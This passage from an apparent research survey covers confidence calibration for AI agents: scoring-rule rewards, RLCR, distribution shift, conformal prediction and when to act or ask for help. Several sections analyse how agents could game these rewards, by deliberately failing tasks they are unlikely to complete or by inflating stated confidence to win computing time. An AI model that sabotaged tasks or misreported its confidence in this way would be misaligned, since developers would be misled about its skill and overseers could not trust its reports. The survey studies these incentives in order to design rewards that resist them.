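| Success + Brier, w = 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Success + Brier, w = 2 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| Success + Brier, w = 5 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 4.40 | 6.00 |

With w = 2, an agent should sabotage any task it has less than a 50% chance of completing, and with w = 5, any task below 80%. Such an agent would still do well on easy tasks, so its developers might attribute the failures to a lack of skill. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and derive the same limit of 1 for the Brier weight. On practical datasets, they found selective hacking under rewards that allow it, while rewards that meet their conditions were resistant to it.

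Even at w = 1, an agent has little incentive to try hard tasks. The expected total is 1 + p², so raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, compared with 0.07 at w = 1/3. Xuan and colleagues point out that at w = 1, a right answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one. They tried a weight of 1/3, and also a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. If the second reward weights calibration equally for right and wrong answers, it is equivalent to the combined reward with w below 1. Their rewards cut calibration error by up to 68% compared with the baselines.

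Some proper scoring rules are unsafe however little weight they have in the reward. The logarithmic rule scores a stated chance of success c as ln c if the agent succeeds and ln(1 − c) if it fails, so the penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the agent's confidence in it rises. If a developer adds this score to a success reward at equal weight, the agent gets a higher expected reward by failing deliberately whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

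Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier rule, it predicted correctly 34% of the time. With the logarithmic rule, it gave the invalid answer in nearly every game and scored zero. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic rule caused no collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%. Training may not find the strategy of giving invalid answers even when the reward favors it, so a good result on one task doesn't show that the reward is safe on another.

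### Training for accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues' main method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the combined reward with w = 1. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that it is correct. The proof extends to any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, provided the success reward is large enough.

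RLCR is also closely related to the abstention scheme. Suppose an agent states c once, and the developer counts it as answering at every threshold t below c and abstaining at every threshold above c. Averaging the rewards over all thresholds, weighting each by 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR rewards, which are 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that other positive weights give other proper scoring rules that do not reward deliberate failure.

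A developer can use this freedom to make the reward punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The Brier rule punishes both equally. At p = 0.5, it subtracts 0.04 whether the agent says 0.7 or 0.3. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a rule that subtracts 0.055 for saying 0.7 and 0.032 for saying 0.3. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rules that punish overconfidence more tended to make models less confident than rules that favour it, which could be useful where an unjustified "yes" is the more dangerous error.

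On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. A separate classifier, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, did slightly worse, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On mathematics problems, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier was better at picking out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

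Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error was still 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09, and its outputs were less than half as long.

Another experiment applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence, not to the model's answers. This prevented the collapse to zero accuracy and gave a calibration error of 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but could barely tell which answers were right.

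### When the stated confidence affects the outcome

The limit on w assumes that stating a number does not change an agent's chance of success. That assumption fails if people act on the number. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies such cases, using the example of a newspaper's AI whose forecast of a bank run leads readers to withdraw their money.

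Suppose an operator gives more computing time to tasks that an agent rates highly, so that its chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5c, where c is the chance it states. The only accurate report is 40%, because stating 40% makes the chance 40%. Under the Brier reward alone, the expected reward is 0.8 − 0.1c, which is highest at c = 0, so the agent would say 0% when its real chance was 20%. Adding a success reward with w = 1 removes the incentive to fail but creates one to exaggerate. The expected total becomes 1 + 0.4c, which is highest at c = 1, so the agent would say 100% to get the computing time, although its real chance was 70%.

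Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, where the highest-scoring prediction is inaccurate even though an accurate one exists. If several predictions are accurate, the rule can also score some higher than others. In their bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. The Brier reward is 0.91 for 10% and 90% but 0.76 for 60%, so it favours more predictable outcomes whether or not they are good for the bank.

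For yes-or-no predictions, a designer who knows how strongly reports can affect outcomes can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But such a rule makes the incentive to be accurate exponentially stronger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, even with this knowledge.

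Their alternative treats the outcome as fixed while adjusting the prediction. If the agent above first predicts 80%, its real chance of success is 60%. Training the prediction towards 60% lowers the real chance to 50%, and further rounds bring both numbers to 40%. Training never rewards the agent for changing the outcome, so the agent has no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

### Predicting the end of a long task

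RLCR scores a model's confidence in a single answer. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step of a long task, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ends, the Brier reward scores each step's stated confidence against whether the whole attempt succeeded.

Hathidara first used recorded attempts in three text environments: ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). Because the outcomes were already fixed, the agent could not increase its reward by failing on purpose. The table shows how well several signals predicted the outcome, measured by AUROC.

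| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy, trained | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

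After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as average to belong to a successful attempt. Some of the improvement in AUROC came from teaching the agent to give a number at all, because the untrained agent often left it out and Hathidara counted a missing number as 50%. On the steps where the untrained agent gave a number, its AUROC was already 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld.

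As noted earlier, step number and output length predicted success well on their own, so the trained agent's confidence scores might largely reflect them. Hathidara therefore removed the part of the confidence that these two factors could explain. The remainder still predicted success, while the untrained agent's confidence, adjusted in the same way, predicted it at close to chance level. Training had thus added information beyond the agent's position in the task.

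The other warning is that training can make token entropy a misleading sign of success. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training made the model choose its words much more decisively, and in ALFWorld average entropy fell to about a sixth of its former level. In TextWorld and WebShop, the AUROC for predicting success from low entropy fell below 0.5, meaning that the model tended to be more decisive in failed attempts than in successful ones. An overseer who had used high entropy as an alarm before training would have had to stop using it afterwards.

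The exact form of the calibration reward made little difference. On WebShop, six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, including the improper reward 1 − |c − Y|. AUROC measures only the order of the confidences, so these results do not show that an improper reward would produce accurate probabilities.

### Difficult tasks and failing attempts

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks, six per task. The basic version weighted success and calibration equally, which is the limit of the safe range. The agent's success rate was 20% before training and stayed at 19–20% with all four calibration rewards, so there was no sign of deliberate failure.

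The live agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of this drop came from learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed attempts are usually longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Training reduced the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, at best slightly better than always stating 5.7%.

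The two highest averages, both about 16%, are probably due to a small bonus that Hathidara added for confidences near 50%, to stop them collapsing to 0 or 1. With the basic Brier reward, this bonus moves the report that earns the most reward from p, the agent's chance of success, to (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent certain to fail earns the most reward by reporting about 14%.

The ranking of steps did improve. Among the most confident tenth of early steps (the first three in each task), the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control agent rewarded for completing tasks and stating a number, but not for calibration, showed no such gain.

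An agent's confidence could rank steps well because the agent recognizes easy tasks or because it notices that an attempt is going well. To separate these abilities, Hathidara compared average confidence between tasks, then compared confidence between successful and failed attempts at the same task. The strictest comparison also matched the step number.

| Comparison (AUROC) | Untrained | Trained, four rewards |
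|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training mainly helped the agent recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, the AUROC across all attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate test without random sampling, the untrained agent gave itself a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. But choosing the more promising half of the tasks by average early confidence worked no better after training, because the untrained agent could already sort tasks well after a few steps.

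None of the four rewards met the test that Hathidara had set in advance, which was whether the agent's estimates in the first three steps became better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The comparison included only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, which is too few to rule out a modest improvement.

The way the agent learns may explain the pattern. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step. This teaches the agent that the task is hard but gives it no example of how a good attempt differs from a bad one.

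In live TextWorld training, the agent's ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, on tasks where Hathidara could compare the agent before and after. But the trained agent's overall AUROC for this comparison was only 0.51, about chance, and the control agent's was 0.52. Hathidara does not attribute the gain to the calibration reward. In live WebShop training, the agent succeeded in under 2% of attempts, too few to test this ability.

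*Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates the chance that an attempt in progress will succeed by comparing it with a small set of finished attempts at the same task, each labelled as a success or a failure. The method learns a representation that separates attempts heading for success from those heading for failure, and bases its estimate on where the new attempt falls among them. Because all the attempts are at the same task, differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the estimate. However, the method requires earlier attempts at that task, which an agent facing a new problem will not have.

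## How confidence behaves when the world or the agent changes

Training can teach an agent to state accurate confidence on tasks like the ones it trained on. For safety, its confidence also has to fall in new situations where it is less accurate. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, cites a US Air Force targeting algorithm that was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. For some simple changes, a developer can calculate what the agent's confidence should be, but other changes don't affect anything the agent sees before it acts.

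### Correcting for a change in frequency

Suppose a detector checks software packages for malicious code. Half the packages in its training data were malicious. One warning sign appeared in 90% of the malicious packages and 10% of the harmless ones, so the detector reports a confidence of 0.9 whenever it finds the sign. In deployment, only 5% of packages are malicious. Out of 1,000 packages, 45 of the 50 malicious ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones have the sign. The detector still reports 0.9 for all 140 of these packages, but only 45 of them, or 32%, are malicious.

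Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly from the detector's report:

new odds = reported odds × (new prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 19 in deployment, so the new odds are 9 to 19, or a probability of 9/28 (about 0.32).

Davis uses the term "prior shift" for a change in how often each class occurs, such as when a robot moves between indoor and outdoor spaces, where different objects are common. Correcting the robot's confidence for this shift requires no retraining, but the original confidence must have been calibrated, and someone must know the new frequencies.

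Sometimes a developer can estimate those frequencies without labels. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) treats the new data as a mixture of the old classes in unknown proportions, assuming that each class still looks the same. If the warning sign now appears in 14% of packages, the share m of malicious packages must satisfy 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.14, which gives m = 0.05.

### Changes that need feedback

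That estimate could be badly wrong if its assumption fails. The sign might appear in 14% of packages because programmers have changed their habits, while nine in ten packages with the sign are still malicious. The right confidence would then be 0.9 instead of 0.32, even though the sign would be equally common in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that nobody can work out a model's accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples without assumptions about the type of shift.

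The problem is worst when the relation between input and outcome changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of everything people used to call a cat now being called a dog, and the reverse. The pictures stay the same, so a classifier would be as confident as before and wrong about almost every picture it used to get right. The lodash upgrade from the first section is a small example of such a change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that this kind of change is undetectable if the new data has no labels.

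A little feedback can be enough to reveal that the agent or its environment has changed. If an agent's 90% confidence is accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that three given predictions all fail is 1 in 1,000, so three straight failures are good evidence of a change.

An agent can also use indirect evidence of change, such as a new version number or the time since its training data ended. Language models may already contain some of this evidence without using it. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed since each model's training data ended, then trained a linear probe on the models' activations to predict those labels. The probe's signal was separate from whether the model was right or unsure, so confidence-based methods miss it. A model has no information about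 events after its training, so the probe presumably detects the kinds of fact that tend to change, such as who leads a government.

Outdated knowledge can do harm when readers can't tell from the answer that it is outdated. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave health guidance using older, less protective thresholds and expressed no doubt about whether they were current.

### How current confidence signals hold up

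Concern that calibration worsens under distribution shift predates today's language models. *CALIBER* (2026) cites 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that confidence can be reliable on familiar data and unreliable elsewhere. Recent tests show that how much calibration worsens depends heavily on the confidence signal and the kind of shift.

Probes are particularly sensitive to their training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 of them. They scored each probe by discarding the answers to which it gave the lowest confidence and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the probe ranked the answers in the best possible order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions with short answers, the table compares a probe on the model's middle layer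 with sequence probability, which is the probability the model gave to its whole answer.

| Probe's training data | Probe | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A range of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability scores the same in every row because it needs no training and the test questions never change. The table therefore shows how poorly a probe's training transfers, but doesn't show that token probabilities stay reliable under every shift. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, while the probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and at most 0.12 on unfamiliar data.

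A new probe trained on the unfamiliar data still worked well, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between the two had changed. Tests on familiar data can also fail to show which probes will transfer. On average across Llama and a Gemma model, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and last-layer probes scored 0.52. On unfamiliar data, the scores were 0.27 and 0.06.

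Stacey and colleagues suggest relying on the probe for inputs close to its training data and shifting toward sequence probability as inputs get farther away. On short answers, this matched or nearly matched the better of the two signals in every setting. It didn't help with long answers, where neither signal was reliable.

Results on code are similar. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked Qwen3-Coder-30B whether programs it had written were correct, then tried to predict which of its verdicts were right. When the programming language changed, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while that of the model's own confidence in its verdicts stayed at 0.64, still slightly below the probe's. A probe trained on competition problems and tested on practical tasks with software libraries did no better than chance, with an AUROC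 of 0.48.

They also built a sturdier probe that used only six directions in the activations. They found these directions, which controlled the verdict, by copying parts of the activations from one program's judgement into another's. The probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.73 when the language changed. But the probe had no clear advantage on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and it mostly detected which problems were hard to judge. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC for Qwen was only about 0.62. Hathidara's trained agents were likewise better at recognizing hard tasks than at noticing failing attempts.

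Some shifts affect calibration much less. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that translating questions into an underrepresented language barely changed GPT-5.4's calibration, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 got somewhat worse at judging its factual recall. In the same tests, models were more confident in answers they had made up than in any other type of error, with confidence averaging 0.84 before they reasoned about the question and 0.76 afterwards. Stable calibration across languages therefore doesn't rule out high confidence in made-up answers.

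### What trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for such confident mistakes. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the models had learned. They used five multiple-choice datasets from three sources: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, in four-option and ten-option versions; generated arithmetic problems, also in both versions; and MedMCQA, which covers medicine, with four options.

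The training data left out whole topics. The medical models, for example, trained on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the questions mainly tested recall.

For each question, the researchers compared two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency measured how strongly the model favoured a single option, whether right or wrong:

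output consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Output consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its output consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

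Before training, the models stated their chance of being right as a percentage that had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights and a linear probe, which together learned to predict accuracy before the model answered. On topics kept out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from written percentages and the second from a probe.

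Despite the improvement, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a serious weakness on medical questions: it was high for questions the model reliably got right, but also for many it reliably got wrong. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was often close to zero. Its confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), whereas on arithmetic the correlation with accuracy was stronger (0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency).

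Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how closely the test resembled the training data. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions. They therefore tested every trained model on all five datasets. A positive number in the table means confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative number means the reverse.

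| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or medicine | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The same pattern held across 38,581 individual test questions. The farther a question was from the training data, the more closely the models' confidence matched their consistency rather than their accuracy. The models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. For MMLU-Pro and medicine, they eventually tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this did not carry over to the other topics.

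The researchers compare the two abilities to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model that tracks consistency uses a property of its own state, which is available for any question. A model that tracks accuracy has learned how well it does on particular topics, which an outside observer could also learn from its results. That knowledge is of little use for unfamiliar topics.

When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This suggests that the probe was not simply reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its final activations.

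A model may be unable to detect some of its own errors by checking whether its answers are consistent. If its training text contains mistakes, it can learn a falsehood as firmly as a truth. When both lead it to favour one answer strongly, consistency can't separate them. A coding model that learned lodash from old projects might say every time that `_.sample()` returns three venues, and upgrading the library would not make that answer less consistent.

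A model's activations may hold evidence against some of its confident answers, since Elbadry and colleagues' probe detected signs of outdated knowledge that were separate from the model's uncertainty. An estimator would have to learn to detect that evidence, and what it learned might not transfer to other kinds of error.

Yax and colleagues studied fairly small models on multiple-choice questions. An agent that can reason, search or run code has other ways to catch a consistent mistake, and larger models might track accuracy across a wider range of questions. Consistency is also a useful sign of accuracy when a model is usually right. The danger is that an agent may learn to trust consistency where it is competent and keep trusting it elsewhere.

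### Shift caused by the agent's own training

An agent's confidence can also become unreliable when the tasks stay the same but further training changes how the agent works. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason and search for evidence in several steps. They applied confidence estimators developed for the original model to the trained one. The table gives AUROC on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

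| Estimator | Main evidence | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | How activations respond to small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, random forest | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE, logistic regression | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Features of the whole trajectory | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the earlier model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
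| P(Sufficient) | Whether the agent has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

P(Sufficient) was the weakest estimator before the training and the best afterwards. HTC, the trajectory score by Zhang and colleagues, lost some accuracy but remained useful. A developer who picked an estimator by testing the original model would probably have chosen one that declined sharply after the training.

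The trained agent's evidence, answers and reasoning all differed from the original model's, so Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences on CCPS and the two versions of MICE. Large gaps in AUROC remained when they gave the trained agent the original model's search results. They then kept only the questions where both models had the same search results and final answer, and the estimators' AUROC was still 0.087 to 0.133 lower on the trained agent.

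Replacing the trained agent's reasoning with the original model's recovered 52% of the remaining loss for the random-forest version of MICE, 45% for the logistic-regression version and 11% for CCPS. Changes in reasoning therefore explain a large part of the problem for MICE but little of it for CCPS. The rest may come from the changed weights, which can produce different activations even from identical text.

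One signal, the stability of the model's answers, remained useful after the training. Ren and colleagues measured it by stopping each run just before its final answer and having the model write five short answers from that point. Suppose the original answer was "1912" and the five new ones are "1912" three times, "1913" once and "1921" once. The share that matches the original is 0.6. The gap between the two most common answers is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and an entropy-based measure of concentration gives 0.41. The average of the three is 0.47.

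This average predicted correctness with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on four datasets, both before and after training. Computing it takes only about 0.8% more tokens, because the agent doesn't repeat its searches. It is closely related to output consistency, the signal that transferred best in Yax and colleagues' experiments. Further training can still make similar-looking signals unreliable, as Hathidara found with token entropy.

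Ren and colleagues used stability to repair confidence without new correctness labels:

1. Train a scorer on labelled runs of the original model, using its activations, statistics about each run and the stability of its answers.
2. Collect unlabelled runs from the further-trained agent. Rank them by how stable their answers are and how well they agree with the original model's answers.
3. Fit a small correction that moves the scores towards this ranking, with a penalty for moving them far.
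4. Convert the corrected scores into probabilities with a calibration curve fitted to the original model.

Across four question-answering datasets, this gave an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with about 0.65 for the best of the other methods. Most of the benefit came from the scorer, which averaged 0.7035 without the correction. The correction added less than 0.02, and average calibration error rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.069. Simple predictors that used only stability reached 0.68.

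The repair improves the ranking more reliably than it improves the probabilities. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, calibration error was 0.009 for the original model and 0.120 for the trained agent. This is probably another case of prior shift, in which training changed how often the agent succeeded but the calibration curve stayed the same. A few labelled results might help more here than many unlabelled ones.

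The correction also needs enough data. With two unlabelled questions, average AUROC fell to 0.631, well below the result with no correction, but with 64 it was 0.716. The tests covered models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions with short answers, where it is easy to check whether two answers match. Like other measures of agreement, stability is harder to apply to an agent's actions, and it doesn't detect mistakes the agent makes every time.

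Users of a closed model may be unable to make this repair, because it requires access to activations and to both versions of the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a provider's updates may change both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike these repairs, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. It uses a system's past errors to construct a region that should contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. The next section describes robots that use such regions, or sets of possible answers, to decide when to ask for help.

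Suppose a household robot predicts where a person will be in one second. Its developer records 99 predictions and measures how far off each one was. To cover the next outcome at least 90% of the time, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, say 0.4 metres. The robot then treats everywhere within 0.4 metres of the predicted position as possibly occupied.

If there are K recorded errors and the allowed miss rate is ε, the developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest, multiplies K + 1 by 1 − ε, rounds up, and takes the error at that position. With eight errors and a 10% miss rate, the position is nine, but there is no ninth error, so the region has to be unlimited.

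The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the recorded errors and the next error are equally likely to occur in any order. If they are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but the region will then be large.

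The 90% is an average over situations. If the robot spends 80% of its time in open rooms and 20% near doorways, its regions could reach that average by succeeding 97.5% of the time in rooms and only 60% near doorways, where collisions may be more likely.

Distribution shift can break exchangeability. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that its statistical guarantee no longer holds when the calibration and test data differ. If a robot was calibrated around adults, 0.4 metres may be far too little around running children.

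Adaptive conformal prediction, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, changes the size of the region after each outcome. It replaces the fixed miss rate in the calculation with an adjustable setting a:

new a = a + γ(ε − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, ε is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. If the target is 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and the setting starts at 0.1, a miss lowers the setting to 0.055 and enlarges the next region. Each success raises the setting by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

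Adding up these updates over T predictions gives

average miss rate − ε = (first a − last a) / (γT)

The setting can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the region covers every possible outcome and there are no misses, while above 1 the region is empty and every outcome is a miss. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if the shift is severe or the errors aren't exchangeable. In the example, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions must be within two percentage points of 10%.

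This long-run guarantee leaves out much of what matters for safety. A robot could meet the 10% target by using an unlimited region nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth, without learning anything about where people will be. Misses can also cluster just after a sudden change, before the region has grown. The rule counts a harmless miss the same as one that leads to a collision, so the misses could occur mostly in the most dangerous places.

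The rule also requires feedback. A robot can see where a person went one second later, but a coding agent may wait weeks to learn whether a patch was sound. If an action can't be undone, enlarging the region after the first miss may come too late.

### When others react to the agent's caution

Even recent feedback can mislead an agent if using it changes how others behave. Suppose a delivery vehicle measures its prediction errors while driving normally, then leaves more space in response. Other vehicles react to the extra space, so the recorded errors no longer reflect how they move. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift because the agent's own change of behaviour causes it.

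The remedy is to repeat the calibration. The agent drives with its current safety margin, collects new errors, computes a new margin and shifts the current one most of the way towards it. It repeats this until the margin barely changes between rounds.

As an example without that smoothing, suppose an agent driving with a margin of q metres always measures a new margin of 0.4 + 0.5q. If it starts at 0, its margins will be 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, approaching 0.8. At 0.8, the margin it measures equals the margin it is using. If each extra metre of margin instead raised the next measurement by more than a metre, the margins would keep growing. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if the margin and the vehicles' behaviour respond weakly enough to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise address predictions that affect their own outcomes by adjusting the prediction until it matches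 the result it produces.

In simulated tests of the method with two vehicles, only one used conformal prediction, while in tests with three, all did. The table shows how often a vehicle's true position fell outside the predicted region, and how often the main vehicle reached its goal in time without any collision.

| Method | Outside region, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success | Outside region, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success |
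|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrate repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrate repeatedly and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the calibration produced regions much larger than necessary, and the cautious vehicle sometimes got stuck. With three, the same calibration produced regions that were too small and missed the true position four times as often as intended. An agent therefore can't assume that acting cautiously will make its old error estimates safe.

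Repeated calibration brought the miss rates close to or below the targets, but the calibration didn't always settle. When Binny and Dixit continued the three-vehicle process without retraining the predictor, regions that had seemed stable began to change again. A developer using this approach would have to keep checking the miss rate after the margin appeared to have converged.

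## Using low confidence to decide when to act, ask or stop

A confidence estimate makes an agent safer only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent can attempt a task alone or ask a person first. Success is worth B, failure costs L, and asking costs c but then secures success. If the agent's chance of succeeding alone is p, the average values are

acting: pB − (1 − p)L

asking: B − c

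Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − p)(B + L) ≤ c. The left side is the chance of failure times everything that failure would lose, including the missed benefit. Solving for p gives

p ≥ 1 − c/(B + L)

With B = 10, L = 90 and c = 2, the agent should act alone only if its chance of success is at least 0.98.

An overconfident agent can lose a lot under this rule. If it reports 0.98 confidence when its real chance of success is 0.80, it acts alone, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 8. An underconfident agent loses much less, because asking about a task it was certain to complete lowers the payoff by only 2.

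It is also hard to check whether an agent meets such a high threshold. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time fails once in 50 tasks on average. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time should be asking, but it still has a 28% chance of failing at most once in 50 tasks.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how an agent would perform at every confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of tasks the agent handles alone, and risk is the failure rate among those tasks. To draw the curve, a developer ranks past tasks by the agent's confidence and measures the failure rate for the most confident tenth, the most confident fifth and so on.

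Agents A and B from the first section each completed six of ten tasks. Agent A gave five tasks a confidence of 0.9 and failed one of them, so its risk is 20% at 50% coverage and rises to 40% at full coverage. Agent B gave every task the same confidence, so it can reduce its coverage only by choosing tasks at random, and its expected risk stays at 40%.

Agent A's better curve is useful only at some stakes. At the stakes above, both agents should ask about everything. Now suppose failure subtracts only 10 and asking subtracts 6, which lowers the threshold to 0.7. Over the ten tasks, always asking is worth 40 and always acting is worth 20. Agent A can get 50 by acting on its five confident tasks and asking about the rest, while agent B can get at most 40.

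Like AUROC, the curve depends only on how the agent ranks its tasks, so the agent needs calibrated confidence, or a record of past results, to choose the right point on it. The curve also weights every failure equally, so a typo in a comment counts as much as a deleted database.

### Exploring, holding back and stopping

Low confidence alone does not determine what an agent should do. The table shows the best choice for an agent with an 85% chance of success, with B = 10, L = 90 and c = 2 unless otherwise stated.

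| Situation | Confidence needed to go ahead | Best choice at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| A person can help and is always right | 0.98 | Ask |
| A person can help and is right 95% of the time | 0.93 | Ask |
| Nobody can help, and the agent has not started | 0.90 | Do not start |
| Nobody can help, and stopping halfway would cost 40 | 0.50 | Continue |
| The agent is in a test copy, where failure costs nothing | 0.80 | Try it |

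The agent therefore also needs estimates of how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Stopping can do harm too. A coding agent that halts halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in neither place, so it is better for the agent to ask before it starts.

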